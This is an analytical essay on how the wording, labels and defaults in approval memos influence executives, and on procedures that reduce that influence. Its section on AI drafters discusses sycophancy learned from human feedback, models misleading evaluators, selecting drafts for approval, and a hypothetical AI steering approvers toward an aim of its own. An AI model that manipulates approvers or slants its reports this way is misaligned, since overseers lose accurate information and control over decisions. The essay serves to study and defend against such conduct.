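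In the first experiment, 440 online participants read about someone who had made a safe or a risky choice in a problem about influenza, then rated that person's competence, warmth, confidence, leadership and morality. They gave better ratings for the safe choice when the wording described gains and for the risky choice when it described losses. In the second, 444 participants could share real money with someone who had accepted or refused a gamble, and the wording again changed which choice they rewarded. In the third, 1,062 participants rated a governor's leadership in a problem about COVID-19. The wording's effect on their ratings was *d* = 0.76, and it did not depend on their education or their score on a test of reflective thinking.

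Dorison and Heller explain the pattern by the observers' own reactions to the wording. Observers preferred the safe plan when they read "jobs saved" and the risky plan when they read "jobs lost", and they thought less of anyone who chose differently. They were therefore penalising unpopular choices, rather than consistency or inconsistency itself. An executive who always takes the safe plan would gain respect under the first wording and lose it under the second.

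The executive's reputation therefore depends on the wording her audience reads, which may differ from the wording in the memo. Suppose the committee approves Plan A after reading that it saves 2,000 jobs, and the newspapers report that 4,000 jobs will be lost. By Dorison and Heller's reasoning, the public may think that a responsible company would have gambled on saving every job.

In *A reputational perspective on rational framing effects*, Dorison (2022) argues that researchers should consider people's goals before they call a framing effect irrational. An executive who wants her colleagues' trust may gain by choosing what they would have chosen. Executives seem to recognise such pressures. Dorison told Georgetown University that participants in executive training repeatedly described the political damage of abandoning a commitment, which is a related problem.

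However, reputation is unlikely to explain most framing effects, because they also appear in anonymous experiments. If reputation were the main cause, people should follow the wording more closely when they have to justify themselves to someone who has read the same text. The results of Miller and Fagley and of Takemura suggest the opposite, although neither experiment was designed to test this explanation. Even when following the frame helps an executive's reputation, the company may end up with the worse plan.

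### A recommendation as a ready justification

A recommendation label can also protect committee members' reputations. If they approve "Plan A (recommended)" and it fails, they can say that they followed the advice of people who had spent weeks on the file, whereas if they choose Plan B and it fails, they have to explain why they rejected that advice. This is an inference about executives and boards, since the label experiments described earlier did not vary how much participants had to justify their choice to others.

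Having to justify a decision could lead an executive to make a worse one. Suppose the drafter recommends the software supplier North, which has a 30% chance of failing, over South, which has a 20% chance. The approver receives one unit of blame for a failure if she followed the recommendation and *k* units if she rejected it. Her expected blame is 0.3 with North and 0.2*k* with South. If *k* is above 1.5, an approver who cares only about blame will choose North, although she knows South is more reliable.

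The evidence from judges fits this account. Kentucky judges responded to a recommendation that contained no new information about risk, and judges elsewhere deferred more just before an election. However, these judges were not approving company investments.

The "recommended" label gives less protection when the audience asks harder questions. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, but in the Trans Union case the court found a short oral presentation insufficient. The label may even count against those who relied on it if the audience distrusts the drafter. When managers propose to buy the company themselves, for example, directors who simply follow management's recommendation will have more to explain than directors who reject it.

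An experiment could test the inference by randomly assigning the label to one of two plans and telling half the committees they will have to explain their choice to an outside panel. If committees use the label to protect themselves from blame, it should have more influence on those expecting the panel. If they use it only as information about the plans, expecting the panel should make little difference to the label's influence, or should reduce it by making them check the drafter's reasoning.

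## An AI system that drafts the memo

An AI system could slant the plant memo even if no person intended it. Language models have habits of wording that serve no aim but can still change a memo's tone. Training or selection could also favour drafts that approvers accept, whether or not the plans are good. Or the system could deliberately pursue an outcome that the approver would reject if she understood it. The evidence is strongest for habits of wording and weakest for deliberate pursuit.

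| Route to a slanted memo | Example | Likely pattern across many memos |
|---|---|---|
| Habit of wording | The model softens "4,000 jobs will go" because it usually softens such phrases | Similar changes whichever plan is better |
| Selection on approval | The company keeps the template whose memos pass most often | A lean towards whatever makes approvers say yes |
| Deliberate pursuit | The system makes Plan B sound attractive because Plan B serves an aim of its own | A lean towards one outcome, even when another plan would pass more easily |

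A single memo would rarely reveal the cause, since any of the three could produce the phrase "saves 2,000 jobs".

### Habits of wording

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models change the tone of a text when they summarise it. Averaged across the models, the summary's sentiment differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases. In 10.12% of cases, the summary gave too much weight to the beginning of the text. A model that does this might leave out a warning about the union if it came late in the analysts' file.

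*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method. Four models summarised 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The share of summaries classified differently from their originals ranged from 14.5% to 34.5% for reviews and from 21.9% to 26.2% for interviews.

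Most of the changes were to or from neutral. Summaries of reviews usually toned down praise, while summaries of interviews shifted from neutral to negative or from negative to neutral. An approver therefore can't correct for these changes by assuming that every AI summary is too positive.

Some of the changes may also be harmless. In one example, a customer likes a tablet's apps but complains about its storage and battery, and returns it. GPT-4o-mini classified the review as neutral and its summary, which also mentions the return, as negative. A reader of either would probably conclude that the customer was disappointed.

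The researchers later tested whether such changes affect decisions. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. However, the researchers had picked examples in which the tone changed drastically, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version of the paper, only 1.4% to 2.2% of reviews changed from negative to positive, so the gap of 32 percentage points doesn't show the effect of a typical summary.

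The full study covered six models: Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-3.5-turbo. Most are small, and all are much less capable than the systems a company would now choose to draft memos, so the rates may not apply to those systems.

Newer models also change what people write. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave a random 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, and about half of these relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without access. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%.

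Participants were randomly assigned, but they decided for themselves how much to use the model, which weakens the comparison. People with no firm opinion may have been more inclined to let it write for them. Another model, GPT-4o, also judged which side each essay took.

A second test avoids self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise them. The models received the same expert feedback the students had used for their own revisions. The students made small changes in various directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction. When making general revisions, the models used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones, whereas the students' use of emotional words typically changed by less than 5%.

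Even when asked to correct only the grammar, a model could alter the argument. One student had written that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In Claude Haiku's version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but America was still not ready. An analyst who asks a model to tidy up the case against Plan B could get back a memo with the same conclusion but the opposite reason for it.

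The essays about money became more neutral, while those about cars tended to become more favourable to the technology. The direction of the slant therefore seems to depend on the subject and the task, so it is hard to predict for a memo about a factory.

Abdulhai and colleagues' third test is closer to an approval because it concerns experts who recommend whether to accept a piece of work. It used about 18,000 reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. For each paper, a detection tool classified one review as human and one as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on the clarity and significance of the research. Both kinds of review covered the same papers, so paper quality cannot explain the difference. But reviewers who hand their work to a model may be more lenient themselves, and the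 detector may have made mistakes.

The wording of the instructions to the model can also slant its recommendation. *CogBias* (2026) cites two studies from 2024 that found language models react to gain and loss wording about as much as people do. If a manager asks an AI system how to avoid "losing 4,000 jobs", the system may be more likely to recommend the gamble than if the manager asks how to "save 2,000". The recommendation the committee receives would then depend on the manager's wording, even if the memo describes both plans fully.

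An accurate text can still influence its readers. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports on a study in which AI-written history summaries shifted readers' opinions, even though the facts were correct and the questions to the chatbot were neutral.

### Training on approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This works well when people can recognise a good answer, but otherwise training may reward answers that only look good.

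*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Preference models, which developers train to predict people's ratings, sometimes scored such answers higher too. Optimising a model's answers for those predicted ratings sometimes made the answers less truthful. A system that learned from executives' ratings of its memos could likewise learn to confirm what they already believed.

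It is less clear whether such training makes models better at misleading people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reported that training on human feedback made a model better at convincing people its answers were correct, without making it better at the tasks. People in the experiment had 3 to 10 minutes to judge the answers, about as long as a board may spend on a routine item.

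But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the experiment's code that had made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. When they fixed the bugs and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. Their criticism is of this experiment, and they do not dispute the general argument that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

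The argument is strongest when evaluators see only part of the situation. *When Your AIs Deceive You* points out that people may then give overly positive feedback because they believe things are going better than they are. An approver who sees the memo but not the analysts' file is in that position. If the memo leaves out a problem, she can't mark the system down for the omission until the problem occurs, and perhaps not even then.

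### The best of many drafts

A company can produce a similar result without training a model. Suppose that different wordings of the same plan change its chance of approval with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The system writes several drafts, all accurate, and submits the one that it expects to do best. The average gain over a randomly chosen draft is

gain = *r* × 3 points × *m*,

where *r* is the correlation between the predicted and the true effect of each wording, and *m* is how far the best of several random draws from a normal distribution lies above the mean, in standard deviations. For 10 drafts *m* is about 1.54, and for 100 drafts it is about 2.51.

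| Number of drafts | Perfect prediction (*r* = 1) | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 1.5 points |

Ten times as many drafts don't even double the gain, so accurate prediction matters more than the number of drafts.

If selection raised the chance of approval by 6 percentage points, a committee that makes 50 decisions a year would approve three more proposals a year. A committee that normally approves 70% of proposals would be unlikely to notice, because chance alone typically moves its yearly total by about three in either direction. By a standard calculation, the company would need about 440 decisions, or almost nine years' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change from the approval rate alone.

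The 3-point figure is an assumption, since nobody seems to have measured it for approval memos. It might be higher for a close choice between a safe plan and a gamble, but it must be lower for many boards. The Israeli boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied rejected or changed only 2.5% of proposals at the vote, so better wording could not have raised their approval rate by 6 points.

Selection can also happen slowly, through choices that look like quality control. Suppose a company tries ten memo templates for 50 decisions each and keeps the one with the highest approval rate. With so few decisions per template, chance would move each rate by about 6.5 points, more than twice the true differences between templates. The winner would appear about 11 points better than average but would actually be only about 1.9 points better. At 50 decisions a year, the test would take ten years.

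A software supplier with many customers could learn much faster which template gets the most approvals. With 1,000 decisions per template, the winning template's true advantage would be about 4.2 points. The supplier might believe it was choosing the clearest template, because approvals are easier to measure than the quality of decisions.

### Predicting how a reader will react

A system that chooses among drafts before anyone votes has to predict how the reader will react. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) explored this problem using a fictional outdoor clothing brand that wants to attract fashion-conscious customers. Language models wrote slogans and product descriptions, estimated what customers would believe about the clothes after reading them, and checked the text for accuracy. A program calculated how much the brand would benefit,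 and the models used the result to revise the text.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each started from a real brand's text and produced versions that scored higher. The scores were a model's estimates of what customers would believe, and did not measure what anyone bought. In the only human test, 55 people judged which qualities the original text suggested, and GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to their combined judgment. The study therefore gives some evidence that a model can predict how people will read one text, but none that the higher-scoring versions would change people's decisions.

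The mathematical part of the study suggests that changing only the wording is a fragile way to influence someone, because a tiny error in prediction can remove the whole benefit. Suppose a committee will approve Plan B if it estimates at least a 35% chance of success. If the system predicts that a draft will raise the committee's estimate to 36%, but the estimate rises only to 34%, the draft achieves nothing. Dütting and colleagues also show that, when the rule for revealing information is fixed, even approximating the most useful belief to create through wording can be computationally intractable.

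Both problems ease if the sender also chooses which information to reveal. The sender can then choose information that leaves some margin for error, so small errors in predicting the reader's beliefs cause only small losses. A drafter who controls both the analysis and the wording is therefore a greater concern than one who only edits someone else's text.

### Persuasive capacity

The largest comparison of AI systems with skilled human persuaders studied conversations rather than documents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The systems included versions of Claude,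 ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The debaters included four world champions, and they had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser by about 7 pence.

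The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They wrote almost 300 words per message, while the debaters wrote 54. An AI system limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit also reduced checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved, more closely than the number of accurate claims did. This correlation does not establish that adding a claim to a given conversation would make it more persuasive.

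Participants were poor at spotting errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up. An approver knows her company better than these participants knew each policy, but she may have no better way to check 37 claims in an hour.

The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later. This fading is less reassuring for an approval than for an election campaign, because a committee usually votes soon after reading the memo and may sign a contract the next week. It could help if the project comes back for a later review.

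None of this research tested executives approving a strategy. Alessa and colleagues studied shoppers, Abdulhai and colleagues studied essay writers and academic reviewers, and Dütting and colleagues simulated customers. Hackenburg and colleagues studied online survey volunteers who had no responsibility for the policies they discussed. The nearest evidence on executives is the Nvidia experiment, which was about forecasts.

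### Deliberate pursuit of an outcome

To steer an approver deliberately, the system would need the ability to persuade her, an aim she does not share, some understanding of how her decision affects that aim, and enough freedom in drafting to act on it. In the persuasion experiments, the researchers supplied the aim by instructing the system to argue for a policy or a charity. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems with misaligned objectives could influence the people who oversee them, but they did not test it.

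A person could supply the aim in a company too. A division head who wants money for a new factory might tell the system to write the strongest possible case. The system would then do what many human drafters already do, but faster and perhaps more persuasively. The evidence on persuasion applies more directly to this case because the system does not need an aim of its own.

If an AI system's memos often led a board to approve projects that made the company more dependent on AI, that would not prove the system intended this result. It could have a hidden aim, or it could have a habit of writing favourably about technology, like the one in the essays about self-driving cars. To tell which, investigators would have to check whether the slant changed when the system had something different to gain.

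### One drafter for every memo

Human drafters also have habits, interests and a sense of what the chair likes to read. But a large company has many drafters, with different slants. Suppose 20 division heads each write one memo, with slants that vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average slant across the 20 memos would typically be only about 0.7 points. If a single AI system writes all 20, its slant does not average out. A committee can also learn that one division head is always too optimistic by comparing her memos with those of her colleagues, but it can't make that comparison when the AI system writes every memo.

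A slant shared by every memo does less harm when the budget is fixed. If the committee can fund only five of 20 projects and the system makes them all sound better by the same amount, the same five should still win. The danger is greater when the committee approves or rejects each proposal separately, or when the system favours some kinds of project over others.

The same system may also set the benchmarks and defaults. A human drafter who compares a division's result with its budget may have to deal with a finance department that prefers last year's result as the benchmark. If one system writes the budget papers, the performance reports and the proposals, it can use the same benchmark in all of them, and the committee may never see another. Its default clauses could also become so familiar that nobody asks who chose them.

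An AI system can write a separate version for each approver with almost no extra work. The evidence that this would make memos more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a larger 2025 study in which personalisation had only small effects and the amount of factual information mattered more. Even if the separate versions persuaded no one, committee members could arrive at the meeting with different impressions of the same plan.

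Finally, the system could learn from every past approval. Experienced human drafters also learn from past approvals, but they remember only some of them and eventually leave. The template calculation suggests that a system would learn little about wording from one committee's votes. The system might learn considerably more from the members' questions, comments and edits.

### Inferences that no longer hold

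Information leakage and implied endorsement are reasonable guides when the drafter wants what the reader wants. Suppose half the plans that reach a committee are good. Human drafters write "jobs saved" for 70% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones, because a promising analysis makes them choose more cheerful words. A committee that reads "jobs saved" should then put the chance that the plan is good at

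(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 70%.

Now an AI system drafts the memos and writes "jobs saved" in every one, whatever the plan's quality. The phrase no longer distinguishes good plans from bad ones, so the chance that the plan is good is 50%, but a committee used to human drafters will still estimate 70%. If the system instead uses the phrase mostly for weak plans, because those need the most help to pass, the percentages for good and bad plans could be reversed. The chance would then be 30%, and the committee's estimate would be 40 points too high.

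The Friday clause raises the same difficulty. If the system added it because memos with such clauses tend to pass, its presence does not mean that anyone judged Plan A sound. A "recommended" label may likewise reflect what the committee has approved before, in which case the directors would be mistaking their own past preferences for independent advice.

These inferences would still work with an AI system that analysed the plans well and chose its words to reflect that analysis. But an approver can't tell from the memo whether she has such a system.

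### Why the effect may be small

The effects of a label, a default clause and favourable wording probably cannot just be summed. If each raised approval by 8 points on its own, a memo with all three might not necessarily gain 24. The label and the clause both hint at what the drafter thinks, so an approver who has noticed one learns little from the other. A memo that favours one option in every paragraph may also make the approver suspicious, and defaults can backfire among people who distrust whoever set them.

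The purchasing managers in Harrison and colleagues' study did not adopt the benchmark in their instructions. An executive who knows what a division ought to earn may likewise pay little attention to the benchmark in the memo.

Bad results could reveal that a drafter slants its memos. The forecasts of an AI system that writes every memo are easier to check than those of 20 people who each write two or three a year, because they accumulate faster. A committee that makes 50 decisions a year would have the roughly 70 comparable results it needs to check odds like Plan B's in about a year and a half, plus the time the projects take to finish. But checking forecasts would not expose a memo that reports the odds correctly and favours the gamble only in its wording, however many gambles the committee approves.

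The most serious objection to focusing on wording is that control over facts may matter far more. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, persuasion increased with the number of claims, and in Dütting and colleagues' model the sender does better by choosing the information as well as the wording. In the plant memo, leaving out the union's two refusals could raise the committee's estimate for Plan B from one in five to one in three, a larger change than the best of 100 drafts achieves in the selection example. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's boards saw a single option in 99% of cases, so whoever chose that option had already made most of the decision before anyone worded the memo.

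## Approval procedures that reduce these effects

A company can limit a drafter's influence without first finding out whether habit, selection or intent slanted its memos. *Debiasing Decisions*, a study of training, lists three ways to improve decisions: changing people's incentives, changing how choices are presented to them, and training them. Most approval procedures change how choices are presented to the approver.

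Some procedures target a single influence on the decision, such as the default clause. Others are forms of decision hygiene, which reduces errors in judgment without first identifying them, as handwashing does with germs.

### A procedure for each lever

| Lever | Procedure | Change to the plant memo | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain-loss wording | State each outcome as both a gain and a loss | "Plan A keeps 2,000 jobs and cuts 4,000" | Tested on a large sample of American adults |
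| Benchmark | Choose it before anyone knows the results | Every paper uses the target that the committee set at the start | Practitioners' advice |
| Default | Require an active choice | The Friday clause goes, and the committee must vote | Indirect and inconclusive |
| Last year's budget | Build the budget from zero | The memo omits last year's spending on each plant and justifies the whole sum | One business game, without published numbers |
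| Recommendation label | Record the approver's view first | Members write down a choice before they see "(recommended)" | Tests of timing found no clear benefit |

Stating outcomes both ways has the best support. In DeKay's experiment, complete descriptions more than halved the gap between the two wordings. He attributed the remaining gap to negations. A memo that always pairs "keeps" with "cuts" also avoids those negations, so it might reduce the gap further, but he did not test that form.

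Lovallo and Sibony (2010), in *The case for behavioral strategy*, advise companies to settle exactly which criteria will count before the decision, so that managers find it harder to change the terms of the debate later. The committee would therefore choose its benchmark, either its own target of 3,000 jobs or its rival's 1,000, before the analysts knew that Plan A saves 2,000. This stops the drafter from picking the more convenient figure, but a target of 3,000 could still favour the gamble.

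An active-choice rule can keep an item on the agenda until the committee decides, so nobody mistakes silence for approval. It cannot remove defaults altogether, because something always happens if nobody votes. Without the Friday clause, for example, the plants stay open. The conference economists who had to choose whether to offset their flights paid slightly more often than those given either default, but chance could explain the difference.

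Lovallo and Sibony find that companies build budgets from zero only when they are in serious trouble. They suggest cutting every unit's budget by a fixed share, such as 10%, and moving the money to better uses. For three units that received €100 million, €40 million and €10 million, this frees €15 million but leaves €135 million where it was. Leaving last year's figures out of the memo goes further. In the business game described by Hall and colleagues, executives who had not seen those figures followed the forecasts more closely.

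Recording the approver's view first may offer less protection than it seems to. In the experiments by Arroyos-Calvera and colleagues, a recommendation had about as much effect on people who had already chosen as on people who had not. The record still lets the company measure how many people change their choice after seeing the label, which an acceptance rate does not show. For example, 12 of 40 committee members might switch to Plan A and 2 might switch away from it.

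### Twelve questions about a recommendation

In *Before You Make That Big Decision*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2011) give executives a checklist for deciding whether to accept someone else's recommendation, reject it or pass it on. They argue that people cannot see their own biases but can learn to spot other people's, so the questions are about the thinking of the team that made the recommendation.

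The executive privately considers whether the team has something to gain, whether it has become emotionally attached to the proposal, and whether anyone disagreed. She then asks the team what analogies it used, what alternatives it considered, what information is missing, where its numbers came from, whether it assumes that success in one area will carry over to another, and whether it is attached to past decisions. Finally, she checks whether the base case is too optimistic, whether the worst case is bad enough, and whether the team is too cautious.

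Several of these questions would improve the plant memo. Asking where the one-third chance came from should reveal the union's two refusals, and asking about alternatives might produce a Plan C. For the worst case, Kahneman and colleagues recommend a premortem, in which the team imagines that the plan has failed and explains how it happened.

None of the twelve questions covers whether the memo describes outcomes as gains or losses, or what happens if nobody decides. A team could reason well and answer every question satisfactorily, yet still sway the approver by writing "saves 2,000 jobs" out of habit. A company concerned about wording would have to add those two questions.

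The article's direct evidence is three stories about executives, all of which end well. In one, a finance chief turned down an investment after discovering that it was meant to prop up earlier spending. The article has no comparison group of executives who decided without the checklist.

### Returns on 1,048 decisions

Kahneman and colleagues also write that companies that worked to reduce bias earned returns up to seven percentage points higher. That figure comes from a survey in which Lovallo and Sibony asked managers about 1,048 major decisions, including acquisitions and large capital projects. The managers reported how far they had followed 17 practices. Eight were about the amount of analysis, such as building a detailed financial model, and nine were about the process, such as discussing views that contradicted the senior leader's.

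Among the 673 decisions with data on return on investment, those in the top quarter for process earned 6.9 percentage points more than those in the bottom quarter. The same comparison for analysis showed a difference of 5.3 points. Lovallo and Sibony also report that process mattered six times as much as analysis, but that figure comes from a separate calculation using managers' ratings of revenue, profitability, market share and productivity.

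The managers described the process after they knew the result, and people tend to remember a successful decision as a careful one. Lovallo and Sibony tried to limit this by asking about performance at the end of the survey, but the managers already knew the outcome. Well-run companies may also hold better discussions and earn higher returns for unrelated reasons. The survey did not measure bias or wording, so it does not establish that removing either raised returns by seven points.

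### Scoring the parts before judging the whole

In the mediating assessments protocol, people score separate aspects of a proposal before anyone judges it as a whole. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony set out the protocol in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review. According to *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from the later book *Noise*, the protocol incorporates most of the book's decision hygiene strategies.

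For the plant closure, the committee would first list a few criteria, such as closure costs, the chance of a pay agreement, the loss of battery engineers and the effect on customers. Different people would then rate each criterion using only the evidence for it, without being influenced by the other ratings. At the meeting, members would review the ratings one at a time and hold back general comments until they had seen them all, then discuss the plans as a whole and vote. The protocol has no fixed formula for combining the ratings, because its designers want experienced executives to use their intuition, but only after they have seen all the ratings.

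Separate ratings should help most with the position of information. The union's refusals would have their own rating next to the cost savings, so they could not be left in an appendix. Separate ratings would help less with gain-loss wording, since a drafter who writes "jobs saved" in every chapter could influence every rating in the same direction. The board also starts from the project team's proposed ratings, each of which is a small recommendation, so members might do better to write down their own ratings first.

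The strongest evidence for the protocol comes from hiring, where dozens of studies have found that structured interviews lead to more accurate decisions than unstructured ones. Kahneman introduced such a method in the Israeli army in 1956, with separate scores for six traits. Plant closures are much rarer than job interviews, so a company has fewer chances to learn which criteria predict success. MIT Sloan Management Review describes one venture capital firm that adopted the protocol. The firm's members said the protocol saved time and had led to several better decisions, but according to the article, measuring the effect would take years.

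### Training the approver

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether a single training session carries over to a decision that participants don't know is a test. Graduate business students in Paris spent 80 to 100 minutes playing a detective game that showed them their own errors and taught them, among other things, to look for evidence against a hypothesis. Some played before working on a business case in one of their regular courses, and others played afterwards. They did not know that the game and the case were connected.

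In the case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, students had to decide whether a racing team should compete on a cold day. They had to compare two graphs to see that the engine would almost certainly fail. Of the 182 trained students, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 untrained ones. The trained students were therefore about 19% less likely to make the worse choice. The journal's abstract also gives 19%, but one version of the paper gives 29%.

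The students picked their own training sessions, so better decision-makers might have signed up earlier. Sellier and colleagues checked this by comparing students who trained within three days before or after the case, and the gap was wider, at 48.0% against 72.7%. The benefit also showed no clear decline after six or seven weeks. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* notes that most studies measure only immediate changes, so evidence over this long a period is unusual.

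Most trained students still made the worse choice. The training targeted confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what you already believe, so the result reveals little about the effects of gain-loss wording. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, a systematic review, cautions that the students may have learned a narrow trick for testing hypotheses. That trick could still help an approver who reads a one-sided memo, if the file also contains the opposing evidence.

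### An invariance audit

A company can run an invariance audit to test whether wording affects its own reviewers' decisions. It randomly gives comparable reviewers one of two versions of a memo that differ only in wording, then compares the approval rates. This resembles a noise audit, in which several professionals judge the same case. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that evaluations in noise audits often differ by 50% or more. An invariance audit therefore needs many reviewers, since they disagree so much even about identical files.

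The approximate number of reviewers per version is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true approval rates for the two versions. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True approval rates | Reviewers per version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | About 90 |
| 60% and 70% | About 350 |
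| 65% and 70% | About 1,370 |

A company makes too few major decisions to supply these numbers. If it made 50 a year and randomly varied the wording of each memo, it would take 14 years to collect the 700 decisions needed to detect a gap between 60% and 70%. It could instead ask 700 managers to spend half an hour each judging an old memo, which would take 350 working hours. Seventy managers who each judged ten different memos would also provide 700 judgments, but these would show the average effect across the ten, which is more useful for testing a template than a particular memo.

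Reviewers in an audit are usually less senior than the committee and have nothing at stake. The legislators reacted strongly to gain and loss wording, which suggests that the difference in seniority alone would not make the audit's results irrelevant. A gap in approval rates could be reasonable because of information leakage, but the company would still learn that a drafter could change the outcome without changing any facts.

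Because an audit identifies the more persuasive version, its results could also help a drafter who wants approval. The company should therefore withhold the results from memo writers and use them to decide when a standard wording is necessary.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model could read 700 memos in minutes, but it can usefully stand in for a committee only if wording affects its choices as it would the committee's. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 Americans on simple gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff, and gain-loss framing had little effect on their choices. Framing affected conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, more than it affected people.

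An audit with reasoning models could therefore clear a memo that would sway a committee, while one with conversational models could overstate the risk. Among the leading models, the highest correlation with people's choices was only 0.42. The study used three pairs of gambles, so models might match people's choices better or worse on a long memo.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested whether extra information reduces the framing effect. The models chose between a safe and a risky option in four scenarios, each with 600 people, 600 units, 600 hectares or $600,000 at risk. Before choosing, they could open up to four of seven cards about the options. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

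| Model | No cards | Up to four cards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 66 |

This is also the closest test of showing models both wordings, because one card described what the options would keep and another what they would lose. But it cannot isolate that effect, because most of the cards counted against the gamble and could have pushed models towards the safe option under loss wording without making them less sensitive to the frame. The models also nearly always opened the worst-case card, which used loss wording, and may often have skipped the one about benefits.

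Chandramouli and Gernand gave the original scenarios and the same cards to 198 students. The gap was 19 points when students opened at most one card before deciding, and was not clearly present when they opened more. However, the students chose how many cards to open, and the gain scenarios always came first, so the comparison does not show that reading more protected them. All six models answered without a reasoning step, and companies can now use much newer ones.

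Running one model 350 times also differs from asking 350 reviewers, because it mostly measures how consistently that model answers a particular prompt. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the scenarios without changing the frame, the gap with no cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found similar instability with other framings, such as stressing short-term or long-term consequences. Reframing changed the models' decisions in 28.6% of cases on average, but a rough average of the published figures suggests that ordinary paraphrasing changed about 18%. An audit with models therefore needs several neutral paraphrases as a baseline.

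Simple instructions may not make a model less sensitive to framing. The prompts that Hwang and colleagues tried did not reduce this sensitivity and sometimes increased it. Standardising the input looks more promising. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) examined advice on high-stakes questions in which the same probability appeared as a gain or a loss. Chandramouli and Gernand report that the wording changed the category of advice in about a third of cases, mostly to or from an uncertain answer. They also report that restating the probabilities in a standard form reduced the effect.

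Models are better suited to auditing the AI drafter itself, since the company then tests the system it uses. It could give the system the same analysts' file many times, ask half the time how to "save 2,000 jobs" and half the time how to avoid "losing 4,000", and compare the plans the system recommends. For human committees, models could at most help choose which memos to test on people, and only after the company had checked that the memos that sway the models also sway people.

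### Delay, rote answers and self-checking

All of these procedures take time. The MIT Sloan Management Review article describes the extra effort of its protocol as trivial, but the people who designed the protocol wrote the article. A board with 20 items and four hours could not score every proposal separately. Kahneman and colleagues reserve their checklist for decisions that are both important and recurring, such as large capital projects, while Lovallo and Sibony also include rare ones, such as major mergers. The company would also have to suspend any clause like the Friday one during a review, so that the delay does not determine the outcome.

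People can also complete a checklist without thinking. Kahneman and colleagues warn against turning quality control into another form of "compliance" or asking only the convenient questions. They also insist that reviewers be completely independent of the team that made the recommendation. An executive who has hinted at the answer she wants is effectively no longer independent. A company could check whether reviewers are paying attention by occasionally giving them a practice memo with a known fault, such as a missing alternative, and counting how many notice it.

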